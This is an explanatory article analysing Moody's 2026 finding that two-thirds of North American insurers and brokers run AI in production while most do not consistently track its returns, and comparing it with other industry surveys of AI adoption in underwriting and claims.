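# Moody's 2026 survey of AI at North American insurers and brokers, and the returns they rarely track

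## What did Moody's find?

In October 2026 Moody's, the American credit-rating group, reported that two-thirds of the North American insurers and insurance brokers it surveyed use artificial intelligence (AI) in live daily business across their core operations. It also found that most do not consistently track the returns. Recamara (2026) reported both findings on 18 October in *AI now mainstream at North American insurers*, an article in the trade publication Insurance Business.

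Recamara's headline, that few of the companies "can prove the payoff", goes a step further than the findings, which concern whether companies regularly track their returns. A company that doesn't might still be able to work out its return if the board asked, and one that tracks carefully might have figures that wouldn't hold up to an auditor's questions.

### The business behind the figures

An insurer, or carrier, takes on a risk in return for a premium and pays the claims. Most insured houses don't burn in a given year, so their owners' premiums can pay for repairs to the few that do. The insurer therefore depends on charging each customer roughly what that customer is likely to cost. Property and casualty insurance covers property and legal liability for homes, cars and businesses. Life insurers pay out when the insured person dies, and often sell retirement income as well.

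A broker finds and arranges insurance for a client, usually for a commission or a fee, and carries none of this risk. A manufacturer that wants cover for a new factory might go to a broker, who collects details of the building, approaches several insurers, compares their offers and helps the manufacturer choose. Much of a broker's cost is staff time, much of which goes on documents. According to Mixides (2026), Moody's judged in June 2026 that brokers with standardised data were in the strongest position to deploy AI.

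Recamara's summary line does not define "core operations". At an insurer, the term would normally include underwriting, claims handling, pricing, issuing policies and customer service. Underwriting means deciding whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price. An underwriter looking at the factory would want to know what it makes, whether it has sprinklers and how often it has claimed before. Claims handling means establishing whether the policy covers a loss, such as fire damage, then valuing the loss and paying the claim. A broker's core work is placing cover, renewing it each year and advising clients.

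The word "across" is also ambiguous. A company that uses AI in underwriting, claims and service clearly uses it across its core operations, but whether a company that uses it only in claims would count depends on how Moody's worded the question. In August 2026, two months before the survey appeared, *AI expected to deliver gradual benefits and new risks* (Mixides, 2026) summarised a Moody's report in which insurers were introducing AI into "selected areas" of their operations. That report is easy to reconcile with the survey if many of the two-thirds use AI in one or two core functions, but harder if "across" means everywhere.

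"In production" is the more definite part of the phrase, and means that a company uses the AI in its regular work rather than in a pilot, or limited trial. Suppose ten claims handlers spend three months testing a program that summarises medical reports, while the rest of the department works as before. That is a pilot, and if the program fails, the company has lost a little time. Once the whole department relies on the summaries to settle real claims, the program is in production, and a failure delays payments to customers. But the term sets no minimum scale, so it covers an insurer with one live system in one office as well as an insurer with fifty systems in every branch.

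### What a return would be

Return on investment, or ROI, is benefit minus cost, divided by cost, over a stated period. Suppose an insurer spends $2.0 million on an AI system over three years, including licences, staff and training, and gains $2.6 million from it in the same period. Its ROI is (2.6 − 2.0) / 2.0, or 30%. Calculating the cost mostly means adding up invoices and hours. The benefit is harder to calculate because it requires a baseline, the measured performance without the system. An insurer that didn't record how long claims took before it introduced the system can't tell how many hours the system has saved.

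Property and casualty insurers already track the combined ratio, which is claims plus expenses as a percentage of premium. It should fall if AI produces returns. An insurer that pays 65 in claims and spends 32 on running the business for every 100 of premium has an expense ratio of 32 and a combined ratio of 97. It makes an underwriting profit of 3, before investment income. A combined ratio above 100 means an underwriting loss. AI could lower expenses by speeding up paperwork, and could lower claims by improving risk selection or fraud detection.

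Brokers have no combined ratio because they pay no claims. The ratio also suits life insurers badly, since they may collect premiums for decades before they pay a claim. A survey of both insurers and brokers therefore cannot use it as a measure for all respondents. They can all answer a question about ROI, but one may be thinking of hours saved, another of lower claims and a third of clients won.

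### Who asked, and whom

Moody's Ratings, a rating agency, grades how likely a company is to meet its obligations, which for an insurer include its debts and its policyholders' claims. Investors use the grades to decide whether to lend and on what terms. Moody's follows AI because it might change insurers' costs and risks, but its analysts do not expect a dramatic effect on credit. One of them described the likely impact as "credit-neutral to positive", according to Insurance Post's *Moody's predicts slow and uneven AI impact for insurers*.

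The parent company, Moody's Corporation, also sells data and software to insurers. Another of its subsidiaries, Moody's Analytics, provides economic research, data and analytical tools, according to the speaker notes for Moody's *2026 North American Insurance Conference* (2026). The Moody's Ratings insurance team took part in that event, which was aimed at insurers, brokers and investors and whose topics included AI in underwriting and claims handling. In June 2026 the group also held Exceedance, a conference for insurance leaders. The sessions in Moody's *Rewriting the Insurance Playbook* (2026) include "The Underwriting Edge" and a keynote on how the company is rewriting its own playbook with "trusted AI".

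Insurance Business lists Moody's Ratings among the article's keywords, which suggests that the survey came from the rating agency and not from the side of Moody's that sells analytical tools to insurers. The group still gains something when those customers hear that AI is now mainstream. The second finding is less obviously good for sales, since it implies that most buyers do not know what they are getting for their money.

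Insurers surveyed by the agency that rates them have a reason to look modern and well run. That would inflate both the share claiming to have AI in production and the share claiming to track its returns. If most respondents still admitted that they do not track returns consistently, that admission is probably more reliable than the claims about AI in production.

Recamara's headline and summary line do not give the number of respondents, the split between insurers and brokers or between life and property-casualty companies, the survey dates, the question wording or the analysts' names. Calling it a survey is also an inference, but a safe one, because the share of companies with AI in production has to come from asking companies.

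Moody's earlier surveys don't help in estimating the sample size of this one. In October 2025 Moody's Ratings published a survey of AI in the Asia-Pacific region, which covered 21 insurers in five markets, 12 in life and nine in property and casualty, according to Asia Insurance Review's *APAC insurers are using AI extensively despite technological challenges* (2025). Moody's questioned 600 risk and compliance professionals worldwide for another survey, reported in *Industry takes cautious approach to AI*.

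In a sample of 21, two-thirds is 14 companies, and a single company answering differently would move the share by almost five percentage points. If the 21 were a random draw from a large population, the 95% margin of error would be about 20 points either way, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 87%. With 600 respondents, the margin would be about four points. The real error could be larger in both cases, because these margins allow only for chance. If companies proud of their AI were more willing to answer, a larger sample would still have that bias.

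Without separate figures for insurers and brokers, readers also can't tell whether adoption differs between them. In a hypothetical sample of 60 insurers and 30 brokers, two-thirds of the companies would have AI in production if 45 insurers (75%) and 15 brokers (50%) did. The total would be the same if two-thirds of each group did. A count of companies also doesn't measure how much of the market they serve. A national car insurer and a county mutual each count once, so the two-thirds of companies with AI in production might write nine-tenths of the premium, or half of it.

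### Most of whom?

The second finding, that "most" do not consistently track returns, is also incomplete. "Most" could mean most of the companies that have AI in production or most of all the companies that answered, and the two readings support quite different conclusions.

Two-thirds of the respondents have AI in production. If the finding is that most of this group don't consistently track what AI returns, then it applies to more than a third of all respondents.

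If "most" means most of all respondents, the published figures establish only that more than a quarter of the companies with AI in production fail to track returns consistently. One-third of respondents have no AI in production across core operations, and all of them might be among the companies that do not track, perhaps because they have nothing to track. Excluding them leaves more than 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 of all respondents, which is more than a quarter of the two-thirds with AI in production. The true share could be far higher, up to all of them.

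For example, in an invented sample of 120 companies, 80 have AI in production and 40 do not. If "most" refers to the 80, at least 41 of them do not track returns. If it refers to the 120, at least 61 do not track returns, but 40 of those could be companies without AI in production, leaving at least 21 that use AI. Recamara's summary line omits the word that would show which group is meant, so the minimum number of AI users who do not track returns could be either 41 or 21.

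Rounding makes little difference. If "two-thirds" stands for 65%, the minimum share of AI users who do not track returns falls from 25% to about 23% on the weaker reading, and if it stands for 68%, it rises to about 26%. The exact share meant by "most" matters much more. If 80% of all respondents had said that they do not track returns, at least 80 − 33 = 47% of all respondents would be using AI without tracking its returns, which is 70% of those with AI in production. If more than two-thirds of all respondents do not track returns, even the weaker reading implies that a majority of AI users do not.

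The stronger reading is more natural, because a survey designer would normally ask about returns from AI only at companies that use it. Moody's may instead have asked every company with any AI at all, including pilots, which would put the result between the two readings. Without the question's wording, the figures show only that the share is more than a quarter of AI users, and probably more than half. Datos Insights' *AI Implementations in Insurance 2026* (2026) reports a similar result with the same uncertainty, finding that most carriers have AI in production but fewer than a quarter can measure its return.

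### Untracked returns and absent returns

On either reading, it doesn't follow that AI brings most insurers no return, because an untracked return can be large, small or negative.

A company could truthfully answer that it does not "consistently" track returns and still know more about them than one that has never looked. It might calculate the ROI of its largest AI system every quarter but ignore a dozen smaller ones. It might have estimated a return when it approved the purchase and never checked it afterward. Or its claims department might count hours saved while its underwriters count policies sold, so that nobody can add the two together.

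In another insurance survey, only 13% of respondents felt very confident that their organisation could accurately develop a measure of AI's ROI, Insurance Journal (2026) reported in May. Yet 74% reported an improvement in workforce productivity and satisfaction, with 63% reporting a small improvement and 11% a significant one. Even if all the very confident respondents saw an improvement, at least 61% of the sample saw one without being very confident that their organisation could measure the return accurately.

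Those respondents may well be right, since a manager can see that a team gets through its files sooner without knowing whether the saving exceeds the licence fee. The improvements were also more directly related to money than staff satisfaction alone, since 49% reported a small gain in efficiency, including the expense ratio and automation, and 10% reported a significant one. But an impression of improvement is weak evidence of a positive ROI, because it leaves out the cost and often the baseline.

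In March, Insurance Journal (2026) quoted Laura Doddington of the broker and consultancy WTW as saying that "lead carriers report measurable returns on investment". Moody's considered the financial benefits of AI to insurers modest so far in the August report that Mixides summarised. A modest average could include some systems that pay for themselves several times over and others that never will, and a company that does not track its returns cannot tell which kind it has bought.

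## What does AI do at an insurer or a broker?

Insurers and brokers use three kinds of AI. A predictive model estimates figures such as the expected cost of insuring a house or the chance that a claim is fraudulent. Generative AI produces text, code or images, and insurers and brokers mostly use it to read, summarise and draft documents. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task with several steps, usually with a generative model choosing each step. It might open an email, look up the sender's policy, request a missing invoice and prepare a payment.

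The examples below follow a business's application for cover and a driver's claim after a collision to show where each kind of AI is used. The steps are typical of the industry, but the figures are invented.

### From application to policy

Suppose the manufacturer in the earlier example wants fire cover for its new factory. Its broker collects an application form, a surveyor's report, photographs and a list of the manufacturer's claims over the past five years. Generative AI can use these documents to draft a summary for insurers and list anything missing. The broker corrects the draft and decides which insurers to approach.

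At small firms, employees often decide for themselves whether to use AI. Sellers (2026), in *Agents are using AI. Their agencies mostly aren't*, reported in October that most independent insurance agents in the United States use AI at work, but few of their agencies have formally adopted it. These agents, like brokers, sell policies from several insurers. If one of them uses a general-purpose chatbot to summarise a client's documents, the agency may save an hour of work without knowing it.

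The insurer then receives perhaps forty pages by email and needs about thirty facts from them, including the address, the wall material, the sum insured and whether the building has sprinklers. Staff used to retype these, or the insurer used software that could handle only fixed forms. Generative AI can extract them from documents of almost any layout and enter them in the underwriting system. Its errors can be hard to spot because a wrong entry looks as plausible as a right one. For example, it might record sprinklers that the manufacturer has planned but not installed. An underwriting assistant therefore checks the entries, or at least those that affect the price most.

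Next, the insurer sorts its applications. Ordinary software rules, without AI, reject applications from trades the insurer does not cover. A predictive model scores the rest, using the extracted facts and outside data such as flood maps. The score might be the probability that the insurer will win the business at a profitable price, and high-scoring applications go to the top of the underwriters' queue. Some insurers let software quote for a small shop without anyone reading the application, but an application from a factory normally goes to an underwriter.

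Another predictive model suggests the price. A common type estimates how often such a factory has a fire, adjusts that frequency for the features of the building, and multiplies it by the average cost of a fire. Suppose that comparable factories have 0.02 fires a year, that woodworking raises the frequency by half, that sprinklers cut it by 40%, and that an average fire costs $400,000. The expected cost of claims is then

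0.02 × 1.5 × 0.6 × $400,000 = $7,200 a year.

If the insurer needs 35% of the premium for expenses and profit, it would charge $7,200 / 0.65, or about $11,080.

An error in reading the documents makes this price wrong, even if the pricing model works perfectly. If the generative AI recorded sprinklers that the factory does not have, the insurer would collect $11,080 for a risk expected to cost it $12,000 a year in claims alone.

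The underwriter can accept the suggested price, raise it because the manufacturer stores solvents near a boiler, require a new fire door, or decline to insure the manufacturer. An AI agent can collect the manufacturer's accounts and inspection records and draft a recommendation. KPMG's *From experimentation to execution* (2026) describes agents that gather data and make initial recommendations in this way for the people responsible for a process. The underwriter still makes the decision, but one with fifty files to clear may mostly just accept the agent's recommendations.

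Once the manufacturer accepts the quote, the insurer issues the policy. The insurer can use generative AI to compare the policy's wording with the agreed terms and list the differences, such as a flood exclusion that wasn't in the quote. The broker can run the same comparison for the manufacturer. Someone at each firm then decides which differences matter. If both firms miss the exclusion, the manufacturer might not find out about it until after a flood.

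One recent project applies AI agents to a later step, deciding how much of each risk an insurer should take. In specialty insurance, which covers unusual or very large risks, several insurers often share a single policy. In the first quarter of 2026, the American insurer AIG and the broker McGill and Partners announced that they would use AI agents to manage the deployment of capacity, the amount of risk that insurers are willing to take on. The portfolio has up to $1.6 billion in premiums, according to Evident's *AI moves into the core insurance value chain* (2026), a review of AI projects that 30 large insurers have made public. AIG expects to take a 25% share, or up to $400 million in premiums. The system runs on Foundry, a data platform from the software company Palantir. If the agents work within limits that underwriters set in advance, the results will depend more on the quality of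 those limits than on anyone's judgement of a single policy.

### From claim to payment

A claim goes through more steps than an application, and insurers use predictive models in more of them. The table shows the steps in a driver's claim after a collision.

| Step | Kind of AI | What goes in | What comes out | Where a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | Generative AI, sometimes within a voice agent | The driver's call or message | Date, place and damage, entered in the claims system | A claims handler corrects the entries |
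| Document and photo reading | Generative AI for documents, predictive model for photos | Police report, medical records, pictures of the car | A summary and a list of damaged parts | A claims handler checks whatever affects the payment |
| Triage | Predictive model | The facts collected so far | Estimated cost and complexity | A manager sets the thresholds for sending claims to specialists |
| Fraud scoring | Predictive model | This claim and past claims | A fraud score | An investigator examines high-scoring claims |
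| Valuation | Predictive model | Damaged parts, repair rates, the car's market value | A repair estimate, or a proposal to write the car off | A claims handler approves or changes the amount |
| Payment | Ordinary software rules, sometimes an agent | The approved amount and the policy limits | A payment, or a proposed refusal | A claims handler decides on refusals and reductions |

Insurers were using AI for several of these steps by the spring of 2025. Datos Insights (2026), a research and advisory firm, described them in its summary of an insurance technology conference in Boston that April. Some insurers' AI extracted relevant information from the first notice and entered it in the claims system, where claims handlers could change the entries before submitting them. Summaries of medical records had proved particularly successful because they reduced thousands of pages to what a claims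 handler needs. Triage also depends on these records, because a claim that seems to involve only a dented door may turn out to include a back injury.

Travelers, an American insurer, has built a voice assistant called Claim Assistant, and Zurich, a Swiss insurer, has a liability tool called ZuriFault. Evident counts both as agentic AI. A voice assistant is useful when a driver first reports a claim, because it can ask follow-up questions that a web form would miss. A liability tool is useful before valuation, when the insurer works out who was at fault and therefore who pays. In most American states, if a driver bears 80% of the blame for $10,000 of damage to another car, the driver's insurer owes $8,000. At 70% it owes $7,000, so a modest change in the estimate of fault can affect the payment more than a careful repair quote does.

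Fraud scoring shows why a person usually has to follow up on a model's output. The early systems that Datos Insights described flagged claims for investigation but did not determine fraud. Suppose that 200 of an insurer's 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and that its model flags 70% of those and 5% of the honest ones. The model would then flag 140 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones. If the insurer refused every flagged claim, more than three-quarters of the claims it refused would be honest. The model is still useful for directing investigators, because 22% of flagged claims are fraudulent, compared with 2% of all claims.

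Payment is the easiest step for insurers to automate when they approve a claim. Decerto (2026), which sells software to insurers, says that approved American claims can run automatically from start to finish, while refusals, reductions and suspected fraud go to staff, partly because of regulation. Few claims departments seem to have got that far. Decerto's *AI Claims Decisioning Framework 2026* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of American claims leaders. Eleven described a mostly manual process in which a claims handler reviews every claim. Six had software that routes claims while people make every meaningful decision, and three had AI that scores or flags claims before a person decides each one. None reported autonomous decisions at scale. The poll is too small to represent the industry, but it suggests that "AI in claims" often means helping a person decide.

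Agents have advanced furthest in handling simple claims. Evident reports that Allianz, the German insurer, has a system of several agents for food-spoilage claims, such as those made when a power cut thaws a customer's freezer. In such a system, one agent might check that the home policy covers spoiled food, another might look for a power cut at the address, and a third might calculate the payment, with a separate program passing results between them. These claims suit automation because the sums are small, the relevant facts are few, and a storm can produce hundreds of nearly identical claims in a day.

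Thorsten Hein, an insurance adviser at the software company SAS, makes a similar distinction in SAS's *New Economist Impact report finds AI is reshaping insurance*. He thinks agents are most valuable for repetitive, data-heavy tasks, and says that more complicated ones, such as calculating complex risk models, still require specialised software and human expertise. SAS sells specialised software, so it benefits from that view, but Allianz's decision to use agents for spoiled-food claims is consistent with it.

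Zurich's Spanish business has been more ambitious. According to Accenture, a consultancy that advises companies on such projects, Zurich Spain redesigned core processes so that AI can carry them out from start to finish, including routing, making decisions and handling exceptions. This seems unusual. Capgemini's *The intelligence era in P&C* (2026), another consultancy's study of property and casualty insurers, identifies a top-performing group of about 10%. Even in that group, much of the AI helps with individual tasks within processes designed for people.

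### Why a pricing model and a document reader are both AI

Insurers used predictive models long before chatbots. SAS notes that AI has long had a role in underwriting and fraud detection, and that recent advances in generative AI brought more investment and attention from boards. Predictive models and generative AI are both called AI because developers fit them to examples instead of writing out every rule. An insurer's actuaries, the specialists who calculate risks and prices, fit a pricing model to the company's own policies and claims. The model may have a few dozen factors, and an actuary can often see how much each one adds to the price. The language model in a document reader usually comes from an outside supplier, which trained it on a huge amount of text. It has billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from them why it summarised a surveyor's report as it did.

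In an insurer's accounts, a pricing model mainly affects claims as a share of premium, while a document reader mainly affects expenses. The insurer in the earlier example has claims of 65 and expenses of 32 for every 100 of premium. If 4 of the 32 goes on reading and retyping documents, a tool that halved this work would lower the combined ratio by 2 points, provided the insurer cut its costs by that amount. A pricing model that avoided just over 3% of claims costs would have the same effect. An insurer can therefore gain less from using AI in every office than from a small improvement in its pricing model.

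The distinction is not always clear. Software that reads documents improves pricing when it detects a missing sprinkler system, and a model that sorts applications saves underwriters' time. But the distinction complicates any survey that asks only about "AI". An insurer whose only AI is a ten-year-old pricing model could truthfully say that it has AI in production, and so could one that bought a summarising tool last month. The older model's benefit is already in the company's results, so only an improvement to the model would count as a new gain.

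The question about returns has the same problem. Actuaries routinely compare the claims a pricing model predicted with those customers made, which is a fairly demanding test of the model. An insurer that does this every quarter might still tell a surveyor that it does not consistently track returns from AI, because it thinks of the pricing model as actuarial work and of AI as the new document tools. Some of the companies behind the finding Recamara reported may have answered this way.

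### Where most of the effort goes

The most common AI uses in production all involve reading and summarising documents, according to a Datos Insights report based on a survey of North American property and casualty executives in the first quarter of 2026 (Krantz, 2026). The Boston conference summary had earlier reported similar uses, with 35% of insurers using AI to summarise and 22% using it to process documents.

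More advanced uses are much newer. For its 2026 eBook, Datos Insights surveyed 42 senior technology leaders at American insurers and found that 17% of the insurers, or about seven companies, were running AI agents. AI-assisted decisions and autonomous claims processing were only just entering production. Neither survey covers brokers, although their work involves at least as much reading.

It makes sense for insurers to begin with documents. A claims handler can check a summary against the original file and still decides the claim. Claims, underwriting and legal staff can also use the same tool with few changes. But the tool may only save time. Datos Insights (2026), in its summary of its 2026 forum for insurance technology leaders, concluded that document processing and similar uses improve productivity but do not materially change underwriting performance, claims outcomes or growth. The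 firm advises insurers on technology, so it has some interest in telling them to attempt more. Still, if a claims handler reads a summary in ten minutes and then pays what the full file would have justified, the summary has only saved time.

KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, reached a related conclusion in September 2026 from an international survey of insurance executives. *Insurers rate themselves AI leaders but none has rebuilt distribution around it* (Recamara, 2026) reports that AI spending was still focused on back-office savings and had not moved to the parts of the business that deal with brokers. The article's Australian edition, also by Recamara, adds that no insurer in the survey had fully redesigned sales, distribution or underwriting around AI. Distribution means how policies reach customers, whether through brokers, agents or direct sales. The finding does not rule out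 partial redesigns, even ones that cover most of an insurer's underwriting.

According to Beinsure's *Why Insurers Are Still Struggling to Turn AI into Real Transformation* (2026), an account of the same KPMG research, many insurers use AI inside existing processes without rethinking them. In the application for factory cover, that would mean software fills in the thirty facts but the file still waits in the same queue for the same approvals. If reading took two hours of a ten-day process, the manufacturer would hardly notice the time saved.

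Almost half of the executives in KPMG's survey nevertheless placed their companies in the top quartile for AI. Only a quarter of companies can be there, so if the sample was representative, at least four in ten of those who did were wrong. Datos Insights reported from its forum that just 8% of insurers believed they were ahead in AI. Since self-assessments vary this much, KPMG's findings on how companies spend their money and what they have redesigned are probably more reliable than their self-rankings.

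The back office may not be the best place to spend the money. KPMG (2026), in a paper from its Singapore firm, argues that AI assistants for insurance advisers offer an outsized return in the Asia-Pacific region, where intermediaries make more than 90% of sales. Insurers there use AI to assist agents rather than replace them. KPMG also warns that generative AI could lead to the sale of unsuitable policies if nobody limits and supervises its output. That risk may be one reason to start with internal documents, where a mistake is less likely to reach a customer. The independence of brokers and agents is another obstacle, because an insurer can change its own claims department but cannot order a broker to work differently.

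The 30 insurers that Evident follows announced 27 new uses of AI in the first quarter of 2026, most of them in claims or in underwriting and pricing, which are central to the business. These figures seem to contradict KPMG's partly because companies tend to announce what is new and impressive (five of the 27 involved agents), and partly because the researchers classify AI uses differently. Evident sorts a tool by the department that uses it, Krantz by what it does, and KPMG by the purpose of the spending. A program that summarises medical records for claims handlers could therefore count as a claims project for Evident, document reading for Krantz and a back-office saving for KPMG.

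## How widespread is AI at insurers, and why do surveys disagree?

Surveys from the past year give results well above and well below Moody's two-thirds. Reuters Events' *Moving Beyond the Pilot* reports that 70% of 130 insurance professionals surveyed had moved AI into full production for underwriting. Verisk, a data company that serves insurers, ran that survey with Reuters Insights. Earnix, which sells AI software to insurers, surveyed executives for *AI Is Everywhere in Insurance, But The Real Race Has Just Begun* (June 2026), and 81% had AI in most or some of their workflows. But 60% of the property and casualty insurers in Capgemini's *World Property and Casualty Insurance Report 2026* (2026) were still exploring AI or running proofs of concept, which are trials to show that an idea can work.

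Some surveys produced both a high count and a low one. Krantz found that most North American property and casualty insurers had AI in production but almost none had achieved widespread adoption. EIOPA, the European Union's insurance regulator, found that 65% of insurers had implemented generative AI, though most of the applications were still proofs of concept, according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). Earnix (2026) reported that only 23% of insurers used AI to process claims in the same survey that produced its 81% figure.

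Three more surveys belong in the comparison. The research firm Celent has asked North American insurers about generative AI every year since 2023, and its analyst Keith Raymond published the latest results on the website of the software company Hyland (2026). The asset manager BlackRock asked insurers' investment staff about AI in its yearly survey, reported in *Different by Design* (2026). EXL, a data and outsourcing company, included insurers in a study of several American industries, which Carrier Management (2026) summarised in August.

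| Survey | Who answered | How many | Where | When | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, in Recamara | Insurers and brokers | Not stated | North America | Published October 2026 | AI in production across core operations | Two-thirds |
| Moody's, in Asia Insurance Review | Life and property-casualty insurers | 21 | China, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Published October 2025 | Any use of AI | Over 80% |
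| Verisk with Reuters Insights | Insurance professionals, including reinsurers and brokers | 130 | Not stated | Undated; asks about plans for 2026 | AI in full production for underwriting | 70% |
| Datos Insights, by Krantz | Property-casualty executives | Not stated | North America | First quarter of 2026 | AI in production; widespread adoption | Most; almost none |
| Datos Insights, eBook | Senior technology leaders at insurers | 42 | United States | 2026 | AI in production; AI agents running | Most; 17% |
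| Capgemini | Senior property-casualty executives | 344 | 18 markets in the Americas, Europe and Asia-Pacific | December 2025 to March 2026 | Exploration or proof of concept; AI at scale | 60%; 10% |
| Celent, in Hyland | Insurers | Not stated | North America | Published June 2026 | Adoption of generative AI | 66% |
| EIOPA, in DLA Piper | Insurers | 347 | 25 countries | Published February 2026 | Generative AI implemented | 65% |
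| BlackRock | Insurers' investment professionals | 463 | 31 countries | August 2026 | At least one scaled use of AI | 73% of top executives, 51% of others |
| Earnix | Insurance executives | 400 | Worldwide | Published June 2026 | AI in most or some workflows; AI in claims processing | 81%; 23% |
| EXL, in Carrier Management | Insurers, within a sample from several industries | Over 300 in all industries | United States | Published August 2026 | AI fully deployed in actuarial work and underwriting | 46% |

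EIOPA's 65%, Celent's 66% and Moody's two-thirds are probably close only by coincidence, because the surveys counted different things. EIOPA counted European insurers that might only be testing generative AI, Celent counted North American insurers that had adopted it, and Moody's counted insurers and brokers with AI of any kind in live use.

### One live system or a whole company

Suppose an insurer has ten core processes, with live AI in two, trials in three and no AI in the other five. It has AI in production and in some of its workflows, but not widespread adoption. If it had to pick a single stage for the whole company, it might well pick proof of concept, because it has more trials than live systems. The same insurer could therefore answer every survey honestly and be part of Earnix's 81%, Datos Insights' "most" and Capgemini's 60%.

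EXL's study found that 62% of insurers' AI pilots reach production, the highest share of any industry it covered. If an insurer runs three pilots and each has an independent 62% chance of going live, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.38³, or about 95%. Pilots at one company tend to succeed or fail together, so the real figure is probably lower. Even so, a survey that counts every insurer with at least one live system will soon count nearly all of them.

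The two Earnix figures fit together in a similar way. Besides the 23% of insurers that use AI to process claims, 18% use it to issue policies and 15% to predict which customers will leave. If 20% of insurers had each of five uses, the share with at least one could range from 20%, if the same insurers had all five, to 100%, if no insurer had more than one. It is therefore hard to estimate the total from the individual shares, or the share for any one department from the total.

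Moody's Asia-Pacific survey also shows that the count depends on the function. Over 80% of the 21 insurers used AI somewhere, and more than 60% used it in customer service and claims management, but product development and underwriting lagged behind, according to Insurance News' *Motor insurers take lead on AI, study shows*. The article also gives a figure of nearly 75% for AI in motor insurance. That figure presumably refers to a smaller group, since 12 of the 21 are life insurers. The group might be very small, because the survey included only nine property and casualty insurers.

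Capgemini (2026) announced in May that only 10% of the industry was successfully scaling AI. But the report's methodology describes this group as the top 10 percent of firms on a maturity score, which combines the stage of adoption with training, governance, data systems and other factors. If Capgemini ranked the insurers and set the cutoff at the top tenth, the result would have been 10% however many of them had AI running at scale. The figure of 60% at the exploration or proof-of-concept stage does not have this problem, so it is more useful.

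### Old models and new ones

Capgemini counts predictive machine-learning models as AI, but it assessed each insurer's stage of adoption only on generative AI and AI agents. An insurer that has priced every policy with a predictive model for ten years, and is now testing a chatbot, would therefore be classed as at the proof-of-concept stage. Celent's 66% and EIOPA's 65% also leave out older models. The published results from Moody's, Verisk, BlackRock and Earnix refer simply to AI, and respondents may have included whatever they considered AI.

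This alone could produce a large gap. Suppose that out of 100 insurers, 60 have a predictive model in production and 40 have a generative system in production, including 30 that have both. A survey of these insurers about AI in general would find that 70% (60 + 40 − 30) have it in production, while a survey of the same insurers about generative AI would find 40%.

EXL's list of common uses suggests that its respondents did count older models. Fraud detection tied with customer service as the most common use, at 54%, and insurers were scoring claims for fraud long before generative AI. The study's figures for agents are much harder to explain. Carrier Management reports that 46% of insurers use agentic AI in actuarial work, underwriting and pricing, whereas Datos Insights found agents of any kind at only 17% of American insurers. EXL's respondents may have counted plans or trials, or called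 ordinary automation agentic. Carrier Management also gives 46% as the share of insurers that have "fully deployed" AI in actuarial work and underwriting, in an article that describes adoption in those areas as less mature, which makes both 46% figures hard to interpret.

### When the survey took place

In Celent's surveys, adoption of generative AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 28% in 2024, 44% in 2025 and 66% in 2026. The last increase was 22 points in a year, so two equally good surveys taken six months apart could differ by about 11 points.

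Capgemini interviewed executives for its survey between December 2025 and March 2026, and Moody's published its North American survey in October. If Moody's surveyed companies in the summer, timing could explain perhaps 10 points of the difference between the two results. This estimate is rough because Celent's trend covers only generative AI, and predictive models spread much more slowly. Even so, a figure from early 2025 is not a reliable measure of AI use at the end of 2026. Moody's Asia-Pacific result, now over a year old, may well understate current use in those markets.

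### Large insurers and small ones

Raymond says some large North American insurers have detailed plans for AI agents, while midsized and smaller ones are still trying out generative AI. For a smaller insurer, adopting it might mean giving staff Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant for office software. Celent's 66% may include both kinds of company.

Most surveys count every company once, so the result depends on what share of the respondents are large. Suppose a market has 20 large insurers, of which 90% use AI, and 80 small ones, of which 50% do. The true share is (18 + 40) / 100, or 58%. A survey of 15 large and 15 small insurers would find 70% on average. Moody's is a rating agency and deals mostly with companies large enough to need a rating, so its sample could easily overrepresent large companies.

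Insurer size explains less of Capgemini's low result. The participants Capgemini thanks in its report include very large insurers (AXA, Generali, Zurich and Nationwide) and small mutuals such as Red River Mutual. If large insurers are ahead and Capgemini still found 60% at an early stage, the way it defined the stages is a more likely reason.

### Agents who use AI and agencies that don't

Surveys of firms that sell insurance can give different results depending on whether they count people or companies. A Liberty Mutual survey of nearly 1,200 agency owners and staff also found the gap that Sellers reported in October between agents who use AI and agencies that have not formally adopted it. In the insurer's survey, 65% had used AI at work at least a few times over the previous year, up from 37% in the 2025 study, and weekly use rose from 18% to 41%, according to IA Magazine's *Agents Using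 AI Save 4 Hours a Week, Says Liberty Mutual Study* (2026). Most of this use came from individual employees rather than from systems the agency had introduced.

The "a few times in the past year" threshold is low enough to include an agent who only asked a chatbot to polish three emails. The weekly figure is a better sign of habit, and it is 24 points lower.

The share of agencies using AI is lower still, at least on a strict definition. *Two-thirds of independent agencies plan to increase AI use this year* (Baluch, 2026) reports a survey by the Big "I", the American trade association for independent agents, in which 31% of agencies did not use AI, 33% were experimenting, 22% used it in limited areas and 8% had made it part of daily work. The share using AI is therefore 8%, 30% or 63%, depending on whether limited use and experimenting count. *Independent Agents Are Past AI Hype* (IA Magazine,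 2026) reports that the software company Vertafore also found about a third of agencies actively using AI and another third experimenting, and adds that larger agencies are investing well ahead of smaller ones.

These results are compatible. If six of an agency's ten employees use chatbots on their own initiative, a survey of its staff would find that 60% use AI. A survey of agencies might count the agency as a user if the owner knows about the chatbots, and as a non-user if the owner doesn't or if the question asks about formal adoption.

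Verisk's survey, by contrast, found the heaviest reliance on AI assistance among brokers and reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers. Verisk's explanation is that brokers use AI to compare offers from several insurers. Verisk's respondents may also work for much larger firms than the typical Big "I" member, which could be a family business in a small town.

The brokers in Moody's October survey are probably also fairly large, because the brokers Moody's rates are those that borrow from investors. If they did resemble ordinary American agencies, the share of insurers with AI in production would have to be higher than the headline figure of two-thirds. For example, if brokers made up a quarter of the sample and only 30% of them had AI in production, 79% of the insurers would need to have it.

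### Who pays for the survey

Verisk's survey appears in a white paper that also promotes Underwriting Assistant, a Verisk product. Readers who download it from Reuters Events can opt in to news and offers from Verisk, so the survey helps Verisk find customers. Earnix sells AI to insurers, and Hyland, which published Raymond's article, sells document management software. All of these companies benefit from high adoption figures, since an insurer that believes its competitors have moved ahead is more likely to buy.

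Capgemini also has a commercial interest, but a low count suits it better. It offers to help insurers move from pilots to full-scale AI, and describes these services at the end of its report. An insurer already using AI smoothly across the company would have little need for them. EXL's message combines a high figure with a low one, as 96% of insurers treat scaling AI as a high priority but only 6% qualify as leaders.

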